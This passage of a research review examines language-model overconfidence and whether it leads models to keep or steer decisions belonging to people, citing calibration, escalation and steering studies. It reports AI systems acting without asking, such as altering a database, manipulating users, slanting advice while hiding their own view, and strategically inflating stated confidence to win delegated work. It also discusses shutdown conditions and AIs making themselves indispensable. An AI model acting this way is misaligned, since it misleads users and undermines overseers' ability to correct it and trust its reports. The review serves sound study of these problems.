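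At best, everyone in the smaller group needs the treatment, the AI reports this, and the designer gains 0.4 per patient. At worst, the AI knows that everyone in the smaller group needs it but reports that nobody there does and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report is consistent with everything the designer knows. The designer treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient. If these were the only two possibilities, the designer should rely on the AI only if the first had a probability above 60%. An honest but overconfident AI that had mixed up the groups might submit the same false report, and the designer would have no way to tell that it was honest.

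Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many patients the AI can affect. If the designer knows that only 25% of patients need treatment, and gives the AI only an attribute that separates 1% of them from the rest, a false report can lead to at most 1% being treated by mistake. Letting the AI affect a larger share of patients increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm. The designer can therefore choose a share that suits the evidence about the AI, without having to decide whether to trust it completely.

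### Warranted and unwarranted influence

An AI's influence is warranted if its judgment has no more weight than its actual accuracy and information justify. The influence of the AI that runs legacy code without asking is warranted, because the user benefits and would presumably agree to this if she knew the odds. The influence of the overconfident agent that changed a company's database without asking was not. Yet each AI could honestly tell an overseer that acting alone was best for the human, so the overseer needs other evidence.

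Carey and Everitt prove that an AI will not harm a human on average if it ensures three conditions. The AI must shut down whenever the human tells it to. The human must be vigilant, meaning that she asks for a shutdown whenever her information suggests that continuing would be worse. Shutting down must not leave her worse off on average, which rules out an AI that protects itself by becoming indispensable. These conditions concern behaviour, so an overseer can test them without knowing what the AI intends.

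But these conditions don't rule out all unwarranted influence. Carey and Everitt point out that an AI could meet them while curing cancer and manipulating someone into giving it more computing power, because that person would still be right to leave it on. Good results don't rule out such influence either. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she tells it, but still shuts down when she would really want it to. Nayebi proves that accepting correction and doing good are logically independent, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

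An overseer can also ask the AI to share what it knows. If the AI in the File Deletion Game told the user which code it had, she could make the decision herself and do even better. If an AI still wants to decide alone after sharing everything relevant, its reason must be something else, such as the time it takes to ask or a low opinion of her judgment. She can then examine that reason separately. Sharing information works less well if it is too complicated for her to evaluate.

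Finally, an overseer can take decisions that the AI wants to make alone, randomly assign some of them to a human, and compare the results. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* describes a similar method, in which a person repeatedly chooses between acting and delegating and learns from the outcomes. In preliminary simulations, this approached the best policy. The paper cautions that trial and error is less suitable when the stakes are high. A company could compare hundreds of project estimates this way, but repeatedly losing its customer records would be too harmful a way to learn.

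## Are current language models overconfident about their own work?

The agents in the earlier examples were overconfident by assumption. Real language models are usually overconfident too, at least on difficult work, but estimates of the gap between their confidence and accuracy range from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points. The estimates vary partly because models and tasks differ, and partly because researchers measure confidence in different ways.

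### Getting a confidence estimate

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If it answers a multiple-choice question with "B", researchers can take the probability of that letter as the model's confidence. This works less well for longer answers. Hu and colleagues point out that the same answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one wording is a poor measure of the model's confidence in the answer.

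Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works with any chatbot. Xu and colleagues note that the replies usually fall between 80% and 100%. Or researchers can ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. If eight answers out of ten are the same, they treat the model as 80% confident. But this measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will appear certain.

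How overconfident a model appears can depend heavily on how its confidence is measured. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares two measures of GPT-4.1's confidence in 554 placement decisions, of which 53% were correct. The model's average confidence was 97% according to its token probabilities, which is severely overconfident, but when the researchers asked for its belief, the average was 55%, close to its actual accuracy.

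A model's calibration also depends on when researchers ask for its confidence. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o expert-level physics questions, and it got a little over 40% right. When it answered each question and stated its confidence in the same reply, the expected calibration error was 43 points. The error fell to 21 points when the model first estimated how many of ten questions it could answer and then answered them separately. The researchers suspect that producing an answer interferes with judging how hard the question is.

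### Scoring the estimates

In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). The model gave each one a probability and then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 problems, mostly because they had already been solved or had no clear answer. By its own estimates, the model should have solved about 54 of the remaining 87, but it solved nine.

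| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Share solved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% | 47.7 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% | 56.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% | 54.8 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% | 45.0 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% | 90.0 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of problems in each row:

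(42 × 47.7 + 19 × 56.8 + 17 × 54.8 + 8 × 45.0 + 1 × 90.0) / 87 ≈ 51.3 points

The model was overconfident in every row, so no errors cancel out, and subtracting the overall success rate (10.3%) from the average estimate (61.7%) gives almost the same figure.

The Brier score works on individual predictions. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

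Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

If a model gives itself a 90% chance of solving a problem and fails, that adds 0.81 to the sum, while a success on a problem it rated at 80% adds only 0.04. Lower scores are better, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's 0.351 is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering "50%" every time. The score also rewards honesty, because a model with a 70% chance of being right can expect 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.30 if it claims to be certain.

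Neither measure isolates discrimination, the ability to tell one's successes from one's failures. A flat estimate of 10.3% for every conjecture would have had a calibration error of zero and an excellent Brier score of 0.093, but no discrimination. Researchers usually measure discrimination by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

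GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714, but its probabilities were far too high. It solved 24% of the problems it gave at least a 75% chance of solving, and 7% of the others. A mathematician could reasonably start with the problems it rated highest. But an agent that acted alone whenever it put its chance of success above 50% would have done so on nearly all 87 problems and usually failed.

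A developer with enough past results can often correct a model's average overconfidence by rescaling its estimates. Rescaling GPT-4.1's token probabilities almost eliminated its average overconfidence in the placement task, but its AUROC stayed between 0.62 and 0.65, whichever measure of confidence the researchers used. Subtracting 40 points from every estimate, for example, does not help an agent identify which of its decisions are wrong.

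The mathematics result probably overstates how overconfident the model would be on a random set of problems, because the model chose the problems itself. Choosing the ones that look easiest tends to select those whose difficulty it has underestimated. However, an agent that decides which tasks it can handle alone selects tasks in the same way. Khaitan and colleagues also observe that human mathematicians are often badly calibrated about open problems, and may spend years on one without success.

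### How training can teach overconfidence

Early language models seemed to judge their own accuracy reasonably well. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced a measure of whether a model can identify the questions it can answer. Kaddour and colleagues credit them with showing that models can predict which questions they will get right. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) summarises evidence that token probabilities match accuracy fairly well after the first stage of training, but that calibration gets worse after developers train a model on human feedback. OpenAI reported this decline in calibration for GPT-4 in 2023.

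The first stage of training, called pretraining, encourages calibration. The model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and unjustified certainty worsens its score because it is penalised heavily for assigning a low probability to a token that does appear. In feedback training, people compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This process does not directly require the model's confidence to match its accuracy.

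Training on human ratings could even make a model more overconfident. If raters can't check the answers and tend to prefer firm ones to hedged ones, the model will get higher ratings by sounding certain, whether or not it is right. This explanation depends on what raters prefer, since raters who checked the answers and marked down confident mistakes would teach the model to be more careful.

Tests that grade answers only as right or wrong create a similar incentive. Hu and colleagues argue that such tests systematically reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model should guess however unlikely it is to be right. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, a model with probability p of being right should answer only if

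p > c / (1 + c)

A penalty of one point makes guessing worthwhile above 50%, and a penalty of three points raises that threshold to 75%.

Developers now train models extensively on problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, and the usual reward is again one for right and zero for wrong. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that this also harms calibration. A model that guesses correctly earns as much as one that knows the answer, and it loses nothing by claiming to be sure. Training a model to say "I don't know" carries its own risk, which is that the model will withhold things it does know. (Some newer methods reward accurate confidence directly.)

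### Coding agents

Kaddour and colleagues tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines of code across about four files. Another instance of the same model then inspected each patch, without seeing the test results, and estimated the probability that it was correct. In a second version, the researchers told the reviewing instance to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

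| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate after ordinary review | Estimate after looking for bugs | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models overestimated their success by 34 to 55 points after an ordinary review, and they could barely distinguish good patches from bad ones. The AUROC figures are imprecise because there were so few successes. The true value for GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.70.

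Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points, but perhaps for different reasons in different models. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad patches. A developer could have improved calibration by rescaling its original estimates, without paying for the longer review. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad patches, which suggests that they found real faults, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. In one case that Kaddour and colleagues describe, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of being correct to a one-line patch that failed. The agent that looked for bugs gave the patch 25%, after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the new information.

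Seeing a finished patch did not seem to help the agents judge it. All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the patch was written, when they had only the task description and the existing program, although none of these differences was statistically significant. On one task, an agent gave a 45% chance of success, citing the risk of having to guess the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a plausible patch, the reviewing agent gave 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a patch that looks reasonable distracts an agent from what makes the task difficult.

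Asking several AIs does not necessarily guard against overconfidence. Before work began, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether an attempt would succeed, and their shared prediction was wrong in 87% of those cases. When told to look for bugs in a finished patch, they agreed in only 44% of cases, but their shared answer was right more often.

In these results, a separate copy of the model judged each patch, and the agent that wrote the patch might have judged it differently. The researchers also had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro assess each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 72% for its own and 91% for GPT-5.2-Codex's. Both models rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher, and it was the more successful model on the full set of tasks. Still, both models' estimates were much too high for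 their own patches and for each other's.

A model that overrates patches in general might overrate the engineer's too, so its overconfidence may not make it less deferential. In the planning example, an agent that underestimated its own errors and the engineer's by the same factor had no reason to seek more influence. To show that coding agents overrate themselves relative to people, researchers would also need to ask them about people's patches.

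### People and models on the same questions

Sun and colleagues gave people and models the same kind of yes-or-no reasoning problems, which they generated automatically so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. All five models overstated their accuracy, OpenAI's o1 by about 20 percentage points and GPT-3.5 by about 60. The models' confidence was similar even though their accuracy differed widely. People answered 66% of the problems correctly and thought they had answered 70% correctly.

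People and models were similarly overconfident when they were certain. People who said they were 100% sure were right 81% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o. They differed when they were less sure. People who thought they had a 50% chance of being right were right 54% of the time, but for GPT-4o and o1, a 10-point drop in confidence went with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy. A fall from 100% to 90% confidence in a model like these is therefore a serious warning to the user.

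In a second experiment, participants answered questions, saw a model's answer, and could then revise their own. Seeing the model's answer, with or without its confidence, raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points. Adding the confidence did not significantly improve accuracy over the answer alone. Seeing the model's answer also made participants more overconfident, by 4.2 points if they saw only the answer and 7.6 points if they saw the model's confidence too.

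The effect came mainly from people who had been unsure. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy by 8.6 points and their overconfidence by 7. When they also saw the model's confidence, their accuracy rose by 11.9 points and their overconfidence by 14.1. People who had been confident from the start hardly changed. When the model's confidence was only 80% to 90%, its answers made people more confident but not more accurate.

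People's and models' average confidence levels were barely correlated across questions (0.08). A question on which a model has low confidence is therefore not especially likely to be one that people are unsure about, so collaboration may benefit from handing such questions to people.

People also seem better than chatbots at revising their self-assessment after a task. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel) describes a 2025 Carnegie Mellon University study in which people and four chatbots predicted how well they would do on a task, did it, and then estimated how well they had done. A person who expected 18 correct answers and got 15 might afterwards estimate 16. The chatbots did not make this kind of adjustment. Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 hand-drawn sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified more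 than 14.

The comparison could be different for newer models, because Sun and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, and the Carnegie Mellon researchers collected their data over two years while the chatbots kept changing.

### When two models both expect to win

Overconfidence is hard to measure when nobody knows the right answer. Prasad and Nguyen avoided this problem by having models debate each other. Only one side can win, so if both are well calibrated, their estimated chances of winning should average 50% over many debates. Ten models took part in 60 three-round debates on six policy questions, and after each speech the models privately estimated their chance of winning.

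The average estimate was 73% after the opening speeches and 83% after the final ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with an estimate of at least 75%, so at least one of them must have been too optimistic. Human college debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, with an average estimate of 65%, but their estimates varied much more from person to person.

The researchers then had each model debate a copy of itself. Although they told the models that their opponents were equally capable, the average estimate of the chance of winning still began at 64% and rose to 75%. When they told the models that this chance was 50%, the average began at 50% and rose only to 57%, and there was no debate in which both sides claimed 75% or more. Stating the odds therefore removed most of the error. The models may have been able to calculate the odds themselves but failed to do so, or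 they may just have repeated the number in their instructions.

Estimating the chance of winning involves comparing oneself with an opponent, so this experiment comes closer than most to testing overplacement, the error of wrongly ranking oneself above others. The timing favoured the model's own side, because each model had just written its latest speech and had not yet seen its opponent's. A careful debater would still allow for the opponent improving its case too. The opponents were other AI systems, so the experiment does not show whether models would overrate their chances against a person.

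### Tests from the second half of 2026

Newer models are more accurate, and some are better calibrated, but overconfidence has not disappeared. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested AI agents on 41 questions about a collection of financial documents, three times each, and gave models a short quiz about reading charts. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on medical questions in September. The table compares average confidence with accuracy.

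| Model | Task | Confidence | Accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% | Khaitan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Financial documents | 98.5% | 82.9% | Sánchez |
| Claude Fable 5 | Financial documents | 91.8% | 89.4% | Sánchez |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medical exam questions | 97.3% | 82.7% | Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho |
| GPT-6 Sol | Difficult diagnoses | 90.8% | 82.4% | Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho |
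| GPT-5.6 Sol | Chart quiz | 97.9% | 97.1% | Sánchez |
| Claude Fable 5 | Chart quiz | 89.3% | 97.1% | Sánchez |

In the financial test, GPT-5.6 Sol had at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers when it had only the relevant documents to search, so its confidence did not help identify its mistakes. Claude Fable 5 was nearly calibrated in that version but became more overconfident when Sánchez added irrelevant documents. Among its answers with at least 90% confidence, accuracy fell from 95% to 89%, while average confidence stayed around 94%. The true gaps between confidence and accuracy are probably somewhat smaller for both models, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers in unexpected formats.

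GPT-6 Sol's confidence estimates on medical questions helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. With the default reasoning setting, their AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.80 on the three larger sets of questions. But the probabilities were misleading, because exam answers that the model rated 80% to 90% likely to be correct were right only 41% of the time. For 162 of the exam questions, the correct choice was "I don't know or cannot answer", and the model chose it for fewer than one in ten of them. This is what one would expect from a model that has learned to guess, although the study did not examine its training.

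GPT-6 Sol was nevertheless very good at diagnosis. It identified the correct condition in 82% of 34 published cases from a medical journal. In the 33 cases with a completed reader poll, an average of 31% of votes went to the right answer. An AI this accurate could overstate its reliability by ten percentage points and still diagnose these cases better than most of the voters.

Overconfidence also appears when models check other models' work. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could decide whether a text contained a particular kind of error. GPT-6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna were both overconfident. Models from other companies that output probabilities for fixed choices instead of writing text were less overconfident, but they were only moderately good at distinguishing their correct decisions from their mistakes.

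Overconfidence varies widely between models, even on the same test. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models questions that combined text and images. All eight were overconfident on average, Claude Sonnet 5 by 10 points and the worst model by almost 60.

In tasks with many steps, an agent also has to keep track of what it has already achieved. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models controlling an agent in simulated homes, where some actions failed or came undone without an error message. As each task went on, the models became better at predicting whether they would finish it, but they increasingly overestimated how much they had completed. They often reported progress when nothing had changed and failed to notice when completed steps came undone. An assistant that overestimates its progress may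 see no reason to ask for help.

On some tasks, a model's confidence can be misleading. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a test in which six models had to identify a teenager's writing. For five of them, confidence was unrelated to accuracy or was higher on wrong answers. Sending only the low-confidence answers to a human for review would have missed many of the mistakes.

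### Where models are underconfident

Models are underconfident mainly on easy tasks. In Sánchez's chart quiz, Claude Fable 5 was right 97% of the time with an average confidence of 89%, and models from Alibaba and xAI were underconfident by about five or six points. Xu and colleagues found that older models also tended to underestimate themselves on easy questions and overestimate themselves on hard ones.

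Some of this happens because models vary their confidence so little. A model that always claims to be 90% sure will be underconfident on questions it gets right 97% of the time and overconfident on those it gets right 60% of the time. People show a similar pattern, but Xu and colleagues found that the models' estimates responded less to difficulty than people's did. An assistant like this might ask unnecessary questions about routine work and fail to ask when the work becomes difficult.

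Models can also become underconfident partway through a task. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates during the coding tasks as well as before and after them. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5 estimated its chance of success at 17%, but the true rate was 27%. Its confidence had fallen by similar amounts in attempts that later succeeded and in those that failed. If the agent had asked for help whenever its confidence dropped, it would have been about as likely to interrupt the engineer during a successful attempt as during a failed one.

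### Do models know how reliable people are?

Relative overconfidence also depends on a model's estimate of how often the person it works with will be right. None of these studies measures that estimate and compares it with the person's record.

Chu and Huang (2026) come closest to answering this question in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*. They gave seven models 324 scenarios in which a model had to decide whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work, help it or take over. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the right choice at all three stages in 97% of scenarios, while the worst did so in 57%. Six of the seven often paid to test a partner when the test wasn't worth the price, sometimes when the result could not have changed what the model did next.

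The scenarios used simulated partners and gave the models the rules for how well each partner performed. The errors therefore show that models can misuse information about reliability, but not whether a model would trust a real engineer too little without such rules.

Models have trouble judging what people find difficult. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compares 21 models' performance on questions with how difficult students find them. In one subject area, more than 90% of the models could solve 70% of the questions that ranked in the hardest third for students. The models' successes and failures predicted difficulty for students even less well than their explicit estimates did. A model that assumed the questions it finds easy are also easy for people would overestimate people's ability on some questions and underestimate it on others.

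There is also evidence that models trust people too much. Hu and colleagues interpret sycophancy, in which a model abandons what it knows to agree with a user's mistake, as overconfidence in the user. The same model could therefore overstate its accuracy when working alone and defer too readily when someone contradicts it.

Sun and colleagues' participants answered 66% of their questions correctly. As a basic test, researchers could easily show a model the same questions and ask it to predict that figure. Predicting one person's reliability would be harder, because she may be much better than average on some questions and worse on others. An assistant needs that more detailed estimate when deciding whether to leave a particular choice to her.

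## Do overconfident models keep or steer decisions that belong to people?

Current models are often overconfident, but the evidence that this makes them take decisions away from people is indirect. Researchers have given models a chance to hand decisions over, altered their confidence, and studied the advice they give. None of the experiments below both changed a model's confidence and measured whether it then sought more influence over a person.

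### When should a model hand over a decision?

An agent escalates when it hands a decision to a human instead of carrying out its own choice. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive a rule for when it should. Suppose that asking the human costs a in her time, and that acting on a wrong answer costs a larger amount, e. If the agent has a probability p of being right, acting alone costs (1 − p)e on average. The agent should escalate if this is more than the cost of asking:

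(1 − p)e > a, or equivalently p < 1 − a/e

If a mistake is four times as bad as asking a person, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. An agent that follows this rule but overestimates its chances by 10 points will act alone whenever its true chance is at least 65%. When its true chance is 70%, acting alone is on average 20% worse than asking.

The rule assumes that the human is always right. This suits the study's tasks, in which models had to predict decisions people had already made. But it also means that an agent can go wrong only by misjudging itself, not by underrating the human.

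The researchers tested eight models on records of hotel bookings, loan applications, film ratings and judgments of whether Wikipedia comments were toxic. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. Most prompts included a hint and its accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied this accuracy to estimate each model's switching point, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

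The switching points ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A figure above 100% means that, on the researchers' fitted line, the model would escalate most decisions even if the hint were always right. A model's size did not predict its switching point. The larger of two Qwen models switched at a higher accuracy than the smaller one (81% versus 56%), but GPT-5-mini switched at a much lower accuracy than the smaller GPT-5-nano (53% versus 91%).

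To infer the models' estimates of their own accuracy, the researchers removed the hints. If a model escalated as often without a hint as it did with one that was 85% accurate, they took 85% as its estimate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%).

### Why overconfidence did not predict who kept decisions

Overconfidence does not appear to be the main reason models keep decisions, because the most overconfident models were not the least willing to escalate. Mixtral 8x7B rated itself highest but escalated readily, while GPT-5-mini was the most willing to act alone even though its average self-estimate was about right. Correcting a model's confidence may therefore do little if the model gives too little weight to the consequences of a mistake.

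This is evidence against the simple claim that overconfidence causes models to keep decisions, but it doesn't show that confidence has no effect. Every model escalated less when the hint was more accurate, so a given model keeps more decisions when it has reason to expect to be right. The models differed so much in how sure they needed to be before keeping a decision that this effect did not show up in comparisons between them. Those comparisons are also imprecise because there were only eight models.

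GPT-5-mini was not overconfident on average, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan applications and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on some Wikipedia comments. Overconfidence could therefore explain why it judged some of the comments without escalating them. The study cannot settle this, because the researchers inferred confidence from how often the models escalated, and they assumed that confidence affects escalation without testing it separately.

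DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to improve the models' choices. The table shows how often two models followed the rule when a mistake cost four times as much as asking.

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stating the cost of a mistake | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

More reasoning by itself made the Qwen model's predictions more accurate, but the model also escalated less, so it acted alone too often. Its decisions about when to escalate improved only when it was given the relative costs and could reason about them.

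Training worked better. After the researchers trained the same Qwen model on examples of reading the accuracy from the hint and calculating the expected loss from acting, it followed the rule almost perfectly, including on film ratings, which were not in its training data. Without the hint, however, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Its arithmetic was still correct, but these figures were too high, and when a mistake was four times as bad as asking, it made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time.

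The training had taught the model to weigh costs but not to judge its own accuracy. Once it followed the rule, its overconfidence directly caused bad decisions about when to escalate. The link between overconfidence and deference may therefore strengthen as developers train models to weigh costs properly, because such models behave more like the rational agents in the theory.

Some agents seem to notice that they are unsure and carry on anyway. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that an agent needs for a task and measures whether it asks a human. Models that completed 75% to 89% of tasks with full information completed only 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask. Most agents never asked, formed a wrong belief and delivered plausible but incorrect work, which is consistent with overconfidence. Claude, however, detected its uncertainty but did not act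 on it, so making such a model less confident might not make it ask more often.

### Changing a model's confidence

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) changed the confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, without changing its task. They gave the model factual multiple-choice questions with an extra option to decline to answer.

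They used a technique called activation steering, which alters the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They compared these numbers between questions where the model strongly preferred answering to declining and questions where it had little or no such preference. Adding the difference as the model processes new questions should make it more confident, and subtracting it should make it less confident.

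The model declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, because it attempted many that it would have declined before, without having become more knowledgeable. The researchers attribute about 67% of the drop in declined questions to the change in confidence and 26% to a change in how confident the model needed to be before it would answer.

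This division may be less clear than it looks, because their measure of confidence included the probability that the model gave to declining. A push partly defined by a low probability of declining will naturally make the model decline less. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a similar experiment that used the model's stated confidence instead. After removing the part of this that overlapped with the model's token probabilities, the researchers could still make Gemma 4 31B decline more often by pushing it towards low confidence. Pushing it towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because it seldom declined anyway.

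Together, these experiments are good evidence that a model's confidence affects whether it commits to an answer. But declining a quiz question is different from leaving a decision to someone else, because nobody takes over the question and the model gains no authority by answering it.

Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, studied whether a model answers a question alone or calls a tool for help, a choice that is closer to deference. They let the model reason about the question, then added one of two sentences to the end of its reasoning: "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer." The model could continue reasoning before it chose. Everything before the added sentence was identical, so any difference in the choice came from that sentence.

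The researchers tested nine open models on two sets of questions. In the median case, a model called the tool 20.6 percentage points more often after the sentence of doubt than after the sentence of confidence. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points. In one example, a model was asked whether Gandhi watched the TV show *Bonanza*. It had already worked out that he died in 1948 and that the show began in 1959, but after the sentence of doubt, it searched the web for both dates.

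The inserted sentences affected whether models called the tool much more than the models' actual ability to answer did. Without an inserted sentence, models called the tool only about 5.6 percentage points more often on questions they would have got wrong alone than on those they would have got right. When a sentence changed a model's choice, the new choice suited its ability 42% of the time, only about two points better than if the researchers had picked the changed choices at random.

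Saxena and Upadhyay also replaced the tool with an expert that the prompt described as free and always right. Under the escalation rule, an agent should ask for free help unless it is certain. Yet the models answered alone on 19% to 96% of questions, depending on the model and the type of question. The rate was highest in a reading test that provided the relevant passages, where it was at least 64% for every model. Having the passages may have made help seem unnecessary, but the nine open models got only 51% to 83% of these questions right without help. The experiment does not show whether the models were far too sure of their answers or ignored the value of free help.

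The inserted sentences also may not have changed what the models believed about their accuracy. A model might treat "I do not feel confident" as a cue to look something up. The neutral sentence "This is the answer I arrived at" usually made little difference, but it reduced one model's tool use by 31 points on one set of questions. The help also came from a tool rather than a person, so a model that answered alone was not overriding anyone.

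### Steering the advice people receive

An AI can leave a decision to a person and still influence it. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested this with 220 contested questions, such as whether an employee should report fraud despite a confidentiality agreement. They first made each of six models pick a side. In separate conversations, they asked each model either to argue for a particular side or to help a user who was already leaning one way.

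All six models argued for either side at nearly full strength when the researchers asked for an argument, but the models' own opinions had more effect when a user asked for help. For example, Qwen3.8-27B preferred REST to GraphQL, which are two ways for software systems to exchange data. It could write an excellent argument for GraphQL on request, but it made a case for REST when a user who leaned towards GraphQL wanted help deciding.

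The models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when they had picked the other side and in 16% when they had picked the same side. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not mention having a view of its own. A user could easily have mistaken such a reply for a neutral assessment.

The models' behaviour varied widely, especially on public policy. GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly agreed with whatever the user thought, while Grok 4.6 pushed its own view. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. All six models pushed their own views much harder on moral questions than on policy.

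The researchers then used activation steering on the three open models to test whether the models' opinions caused the slant. They found a pattern of internal activity that showed whether a model agreed with a given position, then pushed the model's activity against that pattern. On a scale where +4 is full support for the model's own side and −4 is full support for the other, Qwen's average reply moved from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral also reversed its advice, but Muse Glimmer's hardly changed. A push of the same strength in a random direction had little effect.

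So in at least two models, the model's own opinion influences its advice. But Pradhan and colleagues changed whether the model agreed with the user, and neither measured nor changed its confidence. Overconfidence is also hard to define for questions with no correct answer, although a model could still overestimate how much its opinion should count in a decision about someone else's life.

Strong opinions may not be enough to make a model steer users' decisions. When the researchers made the models choose, Muse Glimmer took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on only 4%, yet the two were about equally reticent when a user asked for help. Muse Glimmer's training may have taught it not to share its views on policy.

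### Confidence as a means of influence

A model might also claim high confidence to gain influence. For example, in the experiment by Arghal and colleagues, the model that earned a fee for each delegated task claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks for which the prompt gave its chance of success as only 15%. These claims therefore did not come from overrating itself.

The model exaggerated its confidence more when the prompt gave more weight to the current fee and less to the next one, since it had less reason to protect its reputation. It could often have earned more by exaggerating further. Where the theory predicts that a strategic agent would always claim high confidence, the model did so on about 72% of the difficult tasks, partly because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate to it.

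Arghal and colleagues also gave the model real mathematics questions, for which it had to estimate its own chances of answering correctly. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82.2% and its accuracy was 72.6%, a gap of 9.6 points. When its fee depended on persuading the user to delegate, the gap doubled to 19.2 points. In this test, ordinary overconfidence accounted for about half of the larger gap and the incentive for the rest.

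A user who saw only the model's reports could not have told the two apart. When the model reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 86.8% of the time outside the game and 74.0% of the time inside it. Its confidence also became less useful for identifying mistakes, as the gap in average confidence between its right and wrong answers fell from about 28 points to 14.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found the same tendency in AI agents competing with each other for tasks, which exaggerated their confidence when their reports determined who would get the work. They exaggerated much less when they were under scoring rules designed to reward honest reports and had help calculating what each report would earn.

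These results make it harder to infer causes from a correlation. If researchers found that the models that express the most confidence also make the most decisions, overconfidence might have led those models to seek influence, or they might have expressed confidence to get it. To find out, researchers would need to compare each model's reported confidence when it has something to gain with its reported confidence when it does not, as Arghal and colleagues did with the mathematics questions.

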